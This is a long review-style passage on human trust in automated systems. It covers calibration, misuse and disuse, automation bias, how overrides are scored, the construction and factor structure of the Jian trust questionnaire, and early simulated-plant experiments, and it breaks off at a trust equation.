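# Human trust in automated systems: calibration, perceived authority and overrides

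## What trust, reliance and calibration mean

Researchers who study human trust in automated systems examine how people decide when to leave a task to a machine, when to act on its advice and when to take the decision back. The field began in human factors, which uses engineering and psychology to study how people work with machines, and many of its early subjects were plant operators and pilots. In 1975 the engineer Thomas Sheridan argued that trust might affect how people deal with automation much as it affects how they deal with each other. Experiments began in the late 1980s, and much of the field now concerns advice from artificial intelligence (AI).

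Automation here means any technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls a process, such as an autopilot, a smoke alarm or a program that flags suspicious X-rays. People sometimes keep relying on a system that is failing, or reject one that would have helped them, as some paper mill operators did with automated controllers. To distinguish these mistakes from good judgement, researchers need more precise terms than people use when they talk about trust in everyday life.

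### Trust as an attitude, reliance as a behaviour

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could be harmed. Current reviews still use this definition. Reliance is a behaviour, either acting on the system's output or leaving the task to it. Trust is relevant only when a person depends on the machine for something.

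Some earlier writers had used "trust" to mean an expectation about what another party will do. Others meant a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to that party, which was the most widely cited definition at the time, and a few meant the state of vulnerability itself. Lee and See distinguished these meanings using a framework from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow.

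Suppose an operator can leave a pump to an automatic controller or run it by hand. She believes that the controller holds the flow steady, because she has watched it do so for a week, and that it works badly during cold starts, because the night shift told her so. These beliefs produce an attitude, partly a calculation and partly a feeling, about whether the controller will do what she needs. The attitude helps to form an intention, such as leaving the pump on automatic this morning, and the act is how she then sets the switch.

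An observer who infers an operator's trust from whether she uses the automation can easily be wrong, because other factors also affect use. In Lee and See's model, the intention to use automation depends on trust together with workload, the effort of engaging the automation, perceived risk and self-confidence. Operators also sometimes knowingly let performance suffer to learn how a system behaves. Even when an operator intends to use the automation, a lack of time or a mistake in setting it up can prevent her from doing so. She may trust a pump's automatic controller and mean to use it, but run the pump by hand because she has no time to switch over after an alarm. Conversely, someone may have to rely on a system they do not much trust, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of how experiments measure people's use of AI advice.

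Of these constraints, self-confidence has the best evidence. Operators with high self-confidence and low trust in the system tend to prefer manual control, while those with low self-confidence tend to prefer the automatic controller. In one study that Lee and See review, errors by a car navigation aid reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city than among those in an unfamiliar one. In another study, participants had more confidence in their own ability than in an automated system, even though the experimenters had modelled its performance on the participants' own behaviour to make the two equally good.

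Reliance also changes people's beliefs about a machine, because it lets them see what the machine does. How much they can learn without relying on it depends on the kind of automation. Users can still see a display that marks possible targets when they ignore its advice, but they can't judge a pump controller that nobody has switched on. An operator who is slightly suspicious of the controller at first may therefore never gather the evidence that would change her mind, while a slightly more willing colleague comes to trust it a good deal. Small initial differences can lead one person to fully manual control and another to fully automatic control.

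Researchers usually measure trust, an attitude, with questionnaires and reliance, a behaviour, from records of what people did. The best-known questionnaire is the 12-item Jian scale. How well trust predicts reliance is an empirical question.

### Misuse, disuse and the false-alarm problem

Raja Parasuraman, a psychologist, and Victor Riley, of the engineering firm Honeywell, gave the two directions of error their standard names in 1997. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which can lead to lapses in monitoring or to biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect or under-use of automation. Parasuraman and Riley also defined abuse, in which designers and managers automate a function without due regard for how it affects the people who must work with the automation. Abuse can cause both misuse and disuse, so a bad override is not always the operator's fault.

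False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and Parasuraman and Riley trace many of them to designers who ignore the base rate, which is how often the dangerous condition occurs. Suppose a hazard is present in 10 of 10,000 checks, and a detector catches all 10 but also sounds in 2% of the harmless checks, giving about 200 false alarms. The detector is right in 98% of checks, but fewer than one in 20 of its alarms is real. An operator who hears only the alarms has good reason to think the detector is poor.

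Designers often accept false alarms because missing a hazard seems worse than raising a needless alarm. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, a study of warnings in a dual-task setting, describes the resulting cry-wolf effect, in which people come to ignore all the advice, including true alarms. This kind of disuse is easier to excuse than algorithm aversion, the choice of human judgement over an algorithm that performs better, because it is a response to experience.

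Misuse and disuse describe patterns in how someone uses a system. In a single decision, over-reliance means accepting a wrong output, and under-reliance means overriding a correct one. An override is any decision to act against an automated output or to take back control, whether or not it turns out well.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's trust in a system and what the system can do. They plot the system's capability on the horizontal axis of a graph and trust on the vertical axis, so the two match along the diagonal. Above the diagonal is overtrust, which tends towards misuse, and below it is distrust, which tends towards disuse. For example, a commuter who naps at the wheel of a car that can only keep its lane is far into the overtrust region.

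Resolution is how finely trust separates better performance from worse. For example, an app that names birds from photographs might be right 95% of the time for common species and 55% for rare ones. If a birdwatcher trusts it about equally for both, her trust has poor resolution, because it differs only slightly where the app's capability differs a lot. Her trust may be well calibrated on average, but it won't help her decide whether to believe the app when it identifies a rare bird.

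Specificity is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between a system's functions and between situations over time. A driver whose trust has high functional specificity can trust her car's speed control while distrusting its lane-keeping. If her trust has low functional specificity, one bad swerve makes her distrust the whole car. High temporal specificity means that her trust changes with conditions, so she trusts the lane-keeping less when snow covers the markings and more when the road clears. With low temporal specificity, her trust would stay at the same year-round average in both conditions.

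The graph is hard to fill in because researchers measure capability in units such as the percentage of correct outputs, but usually measure trust as a rating on a scale of agreement. These measures don't show whether 5 out of 7 is too much trust for a machine that is right 80% of the time. Asking people to estimate the machine's accuracy as a percentage solves the problem of units, but such an estimate is a belief, which comes one step before trust in the chain. This is one reason why many researchers now judge appropriateness from people's decisions instead.

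### What people judge: performance, process, purpose

Lee and See describe three kinds of information that people need to calibrate their trust in automation: performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the automation does now and has done in the past, including its reliability, predictability and ability. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the present use falls within what they intended. For a navigation app, a record of punctual arrivals is information about performance, and knowing that the app uses live traffic reports is information about process. A lorry driver who follows an app designed for cars towards a low bridge has overlooked the app's purpose.

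Performance, process and purpose correspond roughly to ability, integrity and benevolence, which researchers use to describe trust between people. Purpose is the hardest to match, since a machine has no goodwill. But a machine does embody its designers' intentions, and people readily ascribe motives to it once it talks.

Trust based on only one kind of information tends to be fragile. Someone who knows only that a system has worked so far has little basis for interpreting a failure, whereas someone who also understands how it works can judge whether the failure is likely to recur. Trust in automation can also develop in a different order from trust between people. Between friends or partners, trust often begins with observed reliability and ends in faith, but operators who had read a written statement of an automated system's purpose began with something close to faith, before they had seen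 how it performed. Some of what people believe about a system's performance is hearsay. In one experiment that Lee and See cite, false alarms slowed people's responses to warnings, but a rumour that the alarms were more accurate than they were counteracted this effect.

### Automation bias and its two errors

A person who has good information about a machine may still not use that information when making a decision. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated cue instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. It leads to omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the automated aid did not report it, and commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong automated directive without checking it or despite contradictory information.

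The psychologist Linda Skitka measured both in an experiment for NASA, reported in *Automation*. In a simplified flight task, 80 undergraduates kept a moving target centred with a joystick and pressed buttons when their symbol passed markers on a map or when gauges ran into the red. Half of them had an automated aid that displayed a prompt at each event and recommended a response. The experimenters told this half that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and other instruments were always accurate, so participants could check the aid's recommendations on the same screen.

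On six of the 100 events, the aid gave no prompt. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The events and screens were otherwise identical, so ordinary inattention cannot explain the gap. On six other events the aid gave wrong recommendations, and the students followed an average of 3.92 of them. Almost a quarter of the students followed all six. In a further experiment, Skitka found that two-person crews made as many errors of both kinds as people working alone.

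The students underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 81% when it was 94%. On the calibration graph, this counts as distrust, which should lead to disuse, yet they followed about two-thirds of its wrong directives. They gave their estimates in a questionnaire at the end of the session, and a general opinion may have little influence on people while they are operating a joystick. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map did make more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and commission errors (0.66).

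The students who had the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for those without it. A person with several tasks may reasonably check a good aid only now and then, and the human-factors researcher Neville Moray has argued that infrequent checks can be optimal, given the effort of checking and the chance of a failure. This argument excuses the students' omission errors better than their commission errors, because the gauge that contradicted the aid was in plain view. Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), call the neglect of monitoring complacency and link it to situations where manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. They find it in experts as well as novices, and report that simple practice does not overcome it.

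### The four outcomes of accepting or overriding

Both of Skitka's errors are forms of over-reliance. In a commission error, the person accepts a wrong directive from an automated aid. In an omission error, the aid fails to signal a problem, and the person accepts its silence as a sign that all is well. If silence counts as an output, every decision made with an automated aid falls into one of four categories, depending on whether the output was right and whether the person accepted it.

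In a yes/no task, an override gives the opposite answer. If a machine is right in 80 of 100 cases, user A might override 4 right outputs and 6 wrong ones, while user B overrides 10 right outputs and no wrong ones.

| Decision | Outcome | Final answer | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts a right output | Correct acceptance | Right | 76 | 70 |
| Accepts a wrong output | Over-reliance | Wrong | 14 | 20 |
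| Overrides a right output | Under-reliance | Wrong | 4 | 10 |
| Overrides a wrong output | Correct override | Right | 6 | 0 |
| **Correct in total** | | | **82** | **70** |

Both users override 10% of the time. One finishes two cases better than the machine alone and the other ten cases worse, so the override rate by itself cannot show whether reliance is appropriate. The arithmetic is general for tasks of this kind:

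*final correct = machine's correct + wrong outputs overridden − right outputs overridden*

Overriding improves the result only if more than half of the overridden outputs were wrong, which is hard to achieve when the machine is right four times in five. Someone who overrode 10 cases at random would on average override 8 right outputs and 2 wrong ones, and would end with 74 correct results. User A can evidently tell right outputs from wrong ones to some extent, while User B does worse than chance.

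The final score also doesn't distinguish between missed errors and needless overrides. A third user who overrode 18 wrong outputs and 16 right ones would also end with 82, having caught nearly all of the machine's errors but changed a fifth of its correct answers to wrong ones. If the task is screening for a disease, and a missed case does far more harm than a needless follow-up, the two scores of 82 could have very different consequences for patients. When there are more than two possible answers, overriding is less likely to improve the score, because a person can correctly reject the machine's answer and still replace it with another wrong one.

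### How current studies measure appropriate reliance

In recent experiments, appropriate reliance tends to mean the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. Researchers disagree about how to measure it. Raees and Papangelis searched the literature from 2018 to 2025 and found 22 experiments that measured it from behaviour. Sixteen reported the accuracy of the final decisions, and eight reported how often people agreed with the machine, which would be 90% for both user A and user B.

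Ten of the 22 studies take what the review calls the traditional view, which compares the final decision with the advice, as the table above does. This comparison leaves out what the person would have decided alone, so it can't show whether someone who accepted correct advice recognised its quality or already had the same answer.

Another ten follow Max Schemmer and colleagues, who in 2023 proposed two measures that require the person to give an answer before seeing the advice. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases with a wrong first answer and correct advice in which the person switched to the advice. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases with a correct first answer and wrong advice in which the person kept their answer.

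Suppose that each of the same two users, working alone, would be right in 60 of the machine's 80 right cases and in 10 of its 20 wrong ones, and that neither changes an answer the machine agrees with. Each user then disagrees with the machine in 30 cases, and the machine is right in 20 of them. User A switches in 16 of those 20 and keeps the first answer in 6 of the other 10, for a relative AI reliance of 80% and a relative self-reliance of 60%. User B scores 50% and 0%, because B switches in 10 of the 20 cases where the machine is right and in all 10 where it is wrong. The ten first answers that B kept were therefore all wrong.

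The exercise also shows how unsettled the terms are. User A accepted 14 of the machine's 20 wrong outputs, which is an over-reliance of 70% by the traditional count. In 10 of those 14 cases, the machine only repeated A's mistake. An alternative formula in the appendix to Raees and Papangelis counts only the right first answers that the advice turned into wrong ones, as a share of all disagreements. It gives 4 out of 30, or 13%. The lower figure is a fairer measure of the machine's effect on A's thinking, but a wrong diagnosis would matter to a patient whether the machine introduced the mistake or only repeated it.

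The remaining two studies use the dominance view of Federico Cabitza and colleagues, which classifies reliance by whether the technology's influence improved or worsened the decision. This view keeps all eight combinations of first answer, advice and final answer, but labels them differently from the other schemes. A person who starts out wrong and takes right advice shows "appropriate reliance" in the traditional scheme and "beneficial over-reliance" in this one. Comparing percentages of over-reliance across papers therefore requires checking the formula each paper uses.

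Most of the evidence behind these measures comes from a narrow range of settings. In 20 of the 22 studies, participants gave an answer, received advice and could then revise their answer. Few workplaces ask people to record an opinion before they see the machine's. Twenty studies relied on lay people or crowd workers, who are paid for tasks on online platforms, and seven used a simulated AI. Nearly all used tasks with a known right answer and advice that participants could accept or reject. Generated text often has no single right answer, and people edit it, keeping some parts and cutting others. Raees and Papangelis found hardly any work on how to measure appropriate reliance on generated text.

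## How Jian and colleagues built a trust questionnaire, and what it measures

In the 1980s and 1990s, researchers measuring people's trust in machines usually wrote their own questions, and several borrowed ideas from studies of trust between romantic partners. In *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998) objected that each questionnaire followed its author's theory of what trust consists of, and that nobody had tested whether people think about trusting machines as they think about trusting each other. The team, at the State University of New York at Buffalo, was working for the US Air Force and started from the words people connect with trust. They ended up with 12 statements, which appeared in a journal in 2000 and which researchers now call the Jian scale.

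Jian and colleagues' questionnaire became the most popular trust questionnaire in the field, though far fewer people have tested it than have used it. Wright, Fiore and colleagues (2024), in *Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors*, found more than 1,400 citations of it on Google Scholar.

### Three studies of words

Jian and colleagues began with seven graduate students of linguistics or English, whom they chose because such students presumably had a good grasp of word meanings. The students wrote down what trust and distrust meant to them. They also sorted 138 words from dictionaries, thesauri and earlier questionnaires by whether each was positively related to trust, negatively related or unrelated. They did this for trust between people, trust in automation and trust in general.

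The team dropped words that most of the seven students considered unrelated to trust in all three contexts, and words such as "assertion" that some students rated as positive and others as negative. They made an exception for words from earlier questionnaires, so they kept "familiarity" even though the students had rated it as unrelated to trust.

The published word counts are inconsistent. Adding 38 words from the students' descriptions to the original 138 and removing 60 gives 116, but Jian and colleagues report 96, and their printed word list leaves about 100. They kept only 30 of these words for the next stage, so the error probably had little effect on the final scale.

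In the second study, 120 students rated how closely each remaining word was related to trust or distrust on a seven-point scale. The team divided them into six groups, so that each student rated the words for either trust or distrust, in only one of the three contexts. The five words most closely related to trust in automated systems were trustworthy, loyalty, reliability, honour and familiarity. For trust between people, honesty and integrity replaced honour and familiarity. Jian and colleagues took such overlap as a sign that people think of the two kinds of trust in much the same way. They then pooled the ten most positive and the ten most negative words from each context and removed the repeats, which left 15 of each.

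Thirty people compared these 30 words with each other, ten for each context. Thirty words make 435 pairs, and everyone rated every pair from "totally different" to "almost the same", which took between one and two hours. For example, one screen about trust between people and automated systems paired "love" with "sneaky". To check that ten people were enough, the team tracked how much the average ratings moved as they added each person, and the movement became small. But the tenth person can shift an average by only a tenth of the gap between their rating and the average of the other nine, so the movement would have shrunk even if people disagreed a lot.

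### From clusters to statements

Jian and colleagues first tried to group the words using the ratings of the 120 students. The groups were hard to interpret, because two words can be equally close to trust without being close to each other. So they turned to the pair ratings and used cluster analysis. A program starts with 30 separate words, joins the two most similar, and keeps joining words and groups until they form a single tree. The tree had two large branches, one of trust words and one of distrust words. Cutting it further from the root gives more and smaller clusters. The team had to choose where to cut, and they picked a level that gave about as many clusters as the 11 to 13 groups from their earlier attempt. They wrote one statement for each of the resulting 12 clusters.

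| Item | Words in the cluster | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | betray, cheat, deception, falsity, lie, misleading, phony | The system is deceptive |
| 2 | sneaky, steal | The system behaves in an underhanded manner |
| 3 | distrust, mistrust, suspicion | I am suspicious of the system's intent, action, or outputs |
| 4 | beware | I am wary of the system |
| 5 | cruel, harm | The system's actions will have a harmful or injurious outcome |
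| 6 | assurance, confidence | I am confident in the system |
| 7 | security | The system provides security |
| 8 | honour, integrity | The system has integrity |
| 9 | fidelity, loyalty | The system is dependable |
| 10 | friendship, honesty, love, promise, reliability, trustworthy | The system is reliable |
| 11 | entrust | I can trust the system |
| 12 | familiarity | I am familiar with the system |

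People rate each statement from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). The first five statements express distrust and the other seven express trust.

The team did not document how it turned the words into statements. Expert reviewers for the HRI Scale Database (2025), a catalogue of questionnaires at George Mason University, point out that the participants judged single words and that it is unclear whether anyone tested the statements. Some statements leave out much of their cluster's meaning. For example, the cluster behind "The system is reliable" includes love and friendship, which the statement doesn't capture. The "dependable" and "reliable" statements came from separate clusters but mean nearly the same thing, and Wright and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between people's answers to them. The 12 items therefore don't measure 12 separate components of trust.

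The same reviewers noticed that the clusters behind the items seem to match the tree for trust between people rather than the tree for trust in machines. The most likely explanation is that the trees' captions were swapped in printing. In the text of the 1998 report, "fidelity" stands alone for trust between people and is paired with "loyalty" for trust in machines, but the printed trees show the reverse.

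### What the correlation of −0.95 shows

In the second study, Jian and colleagues compared each word's average trust rating with its average distrust rating. The correlation was −0.96 for trust in general and −0.95 both for trust between people and for trust in machines. They concluded that trust and distrust are opposite ends of one dimension, and that a questionnaire doesn't need a separate scale for each. They calculated that anything other than this dimension could account for at most 10% of the variation in the ratings.

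That variation is between words, because each data point is one word's ratings averaged over a group of people. "Honesty" suggests trust and not distrust, "cheat" does the reverse, and a list with plenty of both kinds of word will produce a correlation close to −1. The correlation is good evidence that English speakers treat trust and distrust as antonyms. It doesn't show that a person can't both trust and distrust the same system, just as a theatre review can contain a lot of both praise and criticism.

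To find out whether one person can both trust and distrust a system, researchers need many people who each rate their trust and distrust of the same system. In the Buffalo study, however, different people rated the words for trust and for distrust, and no participant used a machine or judged a particular one.

Jian and colleagues called their scale a proposal and said that it needed validation. They suggested testing it by having people work with an automated control system or a source of information while its quality declined. The scale would pass the test if people relied on the system or source less and also gave it lower trust ratings.

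### One factor or two

Most of the later tests addressed the narrower question of whether the 12 answers reflect one attitude or two. Researchers study this with factor analysis, which identifies answers that rise and fall together across people. If all 12 reflected a single attitude, people who rated a system as more reliable should also rate it as less deceptive to a matching degree, apart from random error. In confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher specifies a structure in advance and checks how closely it reproduces the correlations in the data.

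Spain, Bustamente and Bliss were the first to try this, in *Towards an empirically developed scale for system trust* (2008). Sixty students did a monitoring task with an automated aid and filled in the scale after each of three trials. According to Wright and colleagues, Spain's team compared models with one factor, two unrelated factors and two related factors, and the last fitted best. In 2023 Sebastian Perrig and colleagues found a similar result for an AI that estimated property prices, but only in a low-risk task and with a system that performed well.

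The largest test came from some of the same researchers. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,500 people online and kept the answers of 1,485. Each person watched a video of a chatbot and a video of a self-driving car, and filled in the scale after each. Each person saw one system perform well and the other fail. The good chatbot answered simple questions correctly, and the bad one claimed that 50 is bigger than 5,000. The good car drove safely through a city, and the bad one seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian at a crossing.

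One factor described the answers poorly. Two factors fit clearly better, but not closely by every standard. Scharowski and colleagues wanted a comparative fit index of at least 0.95, and it was 0.887 for one factor and 0.952 for two. The root mean square error of approximation should be below 0.06, but it was 0.157 for one factor and 0.103 for two.

Across all the responses, trust and distrust scores correlated at −0.70, much weaker than the −0.95 between words. Much of this correlation comes from differences between the videos. A car that drives at a pedestrian lowers most viewers' trust and raises their distrust, so the two scores would correlate negatively across the sample even if they were only loosely linked among people judging the same car. Removing this effect, using the published means and standard deviations, leaves a correlation of roughly −0.46 among people who watched the same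 video, so either score accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the other.

A two-factor result might still reflect the questionnaire's design more than the structure of trust. The five distrust items are all worded negatively and come first, and the seven trust items are all worded positively and come last. Some people misread negative statements, and some tend to mark high numbers whatever the statement. Either habit can make a single attitude appear as two factors. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but reply that theorists of trust between people have long had reasons to separate trust from distrust, whereas nobody has comparable reasons to split, say, the usability of a website. This is a reason to expect two factors, but it doesn't show that these two are the trust and distrust those theorists describe.

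Their other evidence has the same weakness. Positive feelings about the video correlated at 0.41 with trust scores and only −0.17 with distrust scores. Negative feelings correlated at −0.32 with trust and 0.46 with distrust. If trust and distrust were exact opposites, the two correlations in each pair should be equal in size and opposite in sign. But a habit of marking high numbers would also strengthen the positive correlations and weaken the negative ones. On a separate questionnaire about trust in the particular situation, the correlations were 0.85 and −0.78, which is close to what exact opposites would produce.

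Reversing the wording of some items would help show why the trust and distrust items split. If "The system is unreliable" grouped with the distrust items, the wording would be the likely cause. If it grouped with "The system is dependable" and "I can trust the system", the case for distrust as a separate attitude would be stronger.

The split also appears among people who have worked with a machine. Wright and colleagues pooled six US Army studies in which people identified targets with an autonomous agent in a simulated environment. They also found two factors, using 503 questionnaires from 91 people. Wariness of the agent and confidence in it correlated at only about −0.27, or −0.47 in each person's first questionnaire. Before the analysis, they had deleted questionnaires that gave the same number for at least three of the five distrust items and at least four of the seven trust items,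 which they considered contradictory. Someone who marked 6 for most items of both kinds may have been careless, but may also have felt both trust and distrust. Deleting such questionnaires makes trust and distrust look more like opposites, so the two factors emerged despite the deletions.

### Scoring one questionnaire both ways

Many studies reverse the five distrust answers by subtracting each from 8, then average all 12 answers into one trust score. Others report separate means for trust and distrust.

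A translator who has used a translation program every day for a year might rate it as follows. The program handles technical manuals well but occasionally omits a "not". She marks 4 for deceptive and 2 for underhanded. She marks 7 for suspicion, wariness and expecting harm, because a missing "not" in a safety manual could injure someone. She also gives 5 for confidence, 3 for security, 4 for integrity, 6 for dependable, 5 for reliable, 5 for trust and 7 for familiarity. A colleague who first opened the program this morning has little opinion either way and marks low numbers throughout.

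| | Distrust items (1 to 5) | Trust items (6 to 12) | Distrust mean | Trust mean | Single mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translator | 4, 2, 7, 7, 7 | 5, 3, 4, 6, 5, 5, 7 | 5.4 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| New colleague | 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 | 3, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 1 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 4.0 |

The translator's distrust answers add up to 27, or 13 after the reversal, and her trust answers add up to 35. The total is 48, which gives an average of 4.0 across the 12 items. Her colleague scores 33 for distrust after the reversal and 15 for trust, which also averages 4.0. Both look lukewarm on the single score, but a manager who wanted to help them would need to know that the translator has a specific complaint, which a better program might resolve, while her colleague just needs experience.

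Scharowski and colleagues recommend calculating separate means for trust and distrust, and strongly advise against a single overall mean. They think high trust together with high distrust is probably best when a system is good at some tasks and bad at others. Their example is a chatbot that writes fine poems but gives bad scientific references.

A simpler explanation is that the translator has one attitude to the program's vocabulary and another to its handling of negation, but the statements only let her judge "the system". With a separate questionnaire for each function, she might report high trust and low distrust for one, and the reverse for the other. One dimension would then be enough, and her apparently mixed feelings would be an example of the functional specificity that Lee and See described. Reporting separate means for trust and distrust is still safer, because readers can combine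 them later but can't recover them from a single mean.

### A defence of the scale, and a shorter form

McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, are less critical of the scale. They also found two related factors, and in their first study the item "I am wary of the system" belonged partly to both. They accept that the wording might have produced the split, or that both factors might belong to a broader attitude of trust. But they consider the scale fit to measure trust in AI as it stands, and they use the single mean.

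Their main argument for the single mean is that the 12 answers are highly consistent, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.94. This can't settle the dispute, because alpha rises with the number of items and the average correlation between them, and it can be high even when a scale measures two things. If the five distrust items and the seven trust items correlated at 0.7 within each block but only at 0.33 between the blocks, after the usual reversal, alpha would still be about 0.92.

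The rest of their evidence comes from short written scenarios, or vignettes. In two studies with 270 people each, participants read about a self-driving car, a virtual assistant that recommends phone plans, or an app for medical diagnosis or flight booking. Some read that the system had performed badly. The assistant, for example, had recommended a plan with poor reception, and the customer was stuck with it for six months. Others read that the system had lacked integrity, for example by listing sponsored plans first without saying so. People who read about a good system gave trust scores 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations higher than people who read about a bad one.

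Trust scores also predicted whether participants intended to use the system. Together with age, gender, education, general willingness to trust and the version of the story, they explained at least 70% of the variation in these intentions. But the questions about intentions came straight after the trust scale and concerned the same imaginary system. Someone who has just marked 6 for "I can trust the system" is unlikely to mark 2 for "I would follow the system's recommendation". No participant had a recommendation to accept or reject, so the studies didn't test whether trust scores predict actual reliance. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that people don't always do what they intend and say that studies of actual behaviour would be valuable.

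They also made a shorter form for researchers who want to measure trust repeatedly during a task without disrupting it. It keeps only items 6, 10 and 11, which cover whether people are confident in the system, find it reliable and can trust it. The team chose these three because they were most strongly linked to the rest of the scale and to intentions to use the system. In two further vignette studies, with 182 and 180 people, half the participants answered the short form and half the full one. The short form distinguished good assistants from bad ones at least as well as the full scale, and it predicted intentions about equally well.

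The two forms aren't interchangeable. People who read about the bad phone plan averaged 3.45 on the full scale and 2.66 on the short one, probably because a poor recommendation needn't be dishonest. Even readers who thought the assistant was useless raised their 12-item mean if they gave low marks for "deceptive" and "underhanded", because the researchers reversed those answers. The short form has only positive items, so it also can't detect distrust as a separate attitude. The translator would score 5.0 on it, the same as someone who marked 5 for the same three items and had no worries.

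McGrath and colleagues cite a review that found 30 separate scales for aspects of trust in technology, besides many single questions. One alternative to Jian and colleagues' questionnaire has the confusingly similar name Trust in Automation, or TiA. The HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025) gives the scale's definition of trust as an attitude of being willing to make oneself vulnerable to an automated system. This definition makes willingness part of the attitude, whereas Lee and See treated it as a later step. The database's reviewers gave the scale a quality rating of 62% and judged that its final items don't capture that definition. Another alternative, the eight-item Situational Trust Scale, measures trust in one particular situation.

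Researchers also alter the questionnaires they choose. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications on trust in AI change the items of an existing questionnaire, and they themselves replaced "system" with "AI". Even small changes can mean that an earlier validation no longer applies. The *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025) examines this risk for the Jian scale. Two studies that report using the scale may therefore have asked different questions and scored the answers differently.

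### What a rating can show about calibration

Trust ratings follow competence when systems differ greatly. In the experiment by Scharowski and colleagues, participants gave the chatbot that answered correctly a mean trust score of 4.57 and a mean distrust score of 2.31. They gave the one that got basic facts wrong 2.00 for trust and 4.81 for distrust. Such ratings can show that people noticed a failure, or that one group trusts a system more than another does. They might be much less sensitive to the difference between a system that is right 90% of the time and one that is right 95%. Neither the videos nor the vignettes included such a comparison.

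A single trust rating is harder to interpret than a difference between two, because a score out of 7 doesn't correspond to any rate of correct answers. The good chatbot made no mistakes in its video, but viewers gave it only 4.57 out of 7. They may have trusted it too little, or been sensibly cautious after seeing a handful of easy questions.

The questionnaire may also bias people's answers. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, tested the original version and found that its ratings lean towards the positive. They also found at least 100 reports that had used it unaltered. Researchers can still compare two groups if the bias is about the same in both. But a company can't treat an average of 5 as proof that its customers trust its product, because the bias may have raised the score.

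Item 12, "I am familiar with the system", causes a separate problem when researchers measure changes over time. Jian and colleagues kept its word after the first study only because earlier researchers had used it, although the students in the second study ranked it among the five words closest to trust in automation. McGrath and colleagues found that the full statement correlates at only 0.33 to 0.39 with the rest of the scale, the lowest figures of any item, and it was also the weakest item in the Army data. People become familiar with anything they use for long enough, whether it works or not. If a user's answer to item 12 rose from 1 to 7 over a month and all the other answers stayed the same, the trust mean would go up by 0.86 and the single mean by 0.5, which a researcher could easily mistake for growing trust.

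A rating also doesn't measure what people do. The students in Skitka's flight task underestimated their aid but still followed most of its wrong directives. In 1998, Jian's team proposed a test that would address this by comparing ratings with behaviour as a system gets worse. Scharowski and colleagues and McGrath's team both still list behaviour as a subject for future research on the scale.

For the translator, such a test would require a record of which sentences she checked, which she accepted unread, and which were wrong. Her distrust score of 5.4 would be well founded if she checked the sentences where a missing "not" could do harm and caught most of the errors. She could give the same answers on the questionnaire but accept those sentences unread, in which case she would be over-relying on the program despite her stated wariness.

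## Trust over time in simulated plants and alarm tasks

About a decade before Jian and colleagues called for tests of their scale against behaviour, researchers had begun comparing trust with behaviour using simpler questionnaires. Students ran a simulated dairy plant whose equipment developed faults, and the researchers recorded how much the students trusted the equipment and whether they left it on automatic.

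### The pasteurisation plant

Jieun Lee (2020) reprogrammed the original simulation for *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*. In this version, raw milk flows from a main vat through a pump and a heater to a three-way valve. Milk that reaches the valve at 70 to 85 °C goes to the output vat. Cooler milk returns to the main vat, and hotter milk, which has burnt, goes to waste. The operator has to pasteurise as much milk as possible without emptying the main vat, because an empty vat shuts down the plant.

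Operators always set the flow and temperature of the heater's steam by hand. They can type in the pump's rate or switch the pump to an automatic controller that matches the rate to the inflow of milk. Like the original experimenters, Lee introduced errors in some sessions. The pump might deliver 10% more than requested or vary at random around the requested rate, and its display might be wrong in the same two ways. After each run, operators marked how much they trusted the pump on a 100-millimetre line. The computer logged their time on automatic, their manual adjustments and the share of milk they pasteurised.

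*Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* (Muir and Moray, 1996) reported the original experiments. Operators used automation they trusted and did the job by hand when they distrusted it, and the correlation between trust and use was high. They also watched the automation less when they trusted it more. These correlations don't show the direction of cause. For example, an operator who watches a pump closely has more chances to see it go wrong, so watching may itself reduce trust.

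Any sign of incompetence lowered the operators' trust, even if it had no effect on the plant's overall performance. Distrust of one function of a component spread to another function of that component, but not to a separate automatic component or to other systems. Their trust therefore had some of the functional specificity that Lee and See later described, though they didn't distinguish well between the functions of a single pump.

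### How trust recovers after a fault

In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), John Lee studied how trust changes after a fault. He did this work under Moray, and the two published papers on it in 1992 and 1994. In their first experiment, participants ran a simulated orange juice plant and rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each of 60 trials over three days. A fault affected trust for several trials. According to Jieun Lee's account of the 1992 paper, trust began to recover even while a fault continued, but it did not return to its earlier level.

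John Lee and Moray first fitted an ordinary regression, in which trust depended on the plant's performance and on whether it had a fault in the current trial. This left out any influence of earlier trials, so they turned to a time-series equation. Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, give it as:

*T(t) = φ₁T(t−1) + A₁P(t) + A₁φ₂P(t−1) + A₂F(t) + A₂φ₃F(t−1) + a(t)*

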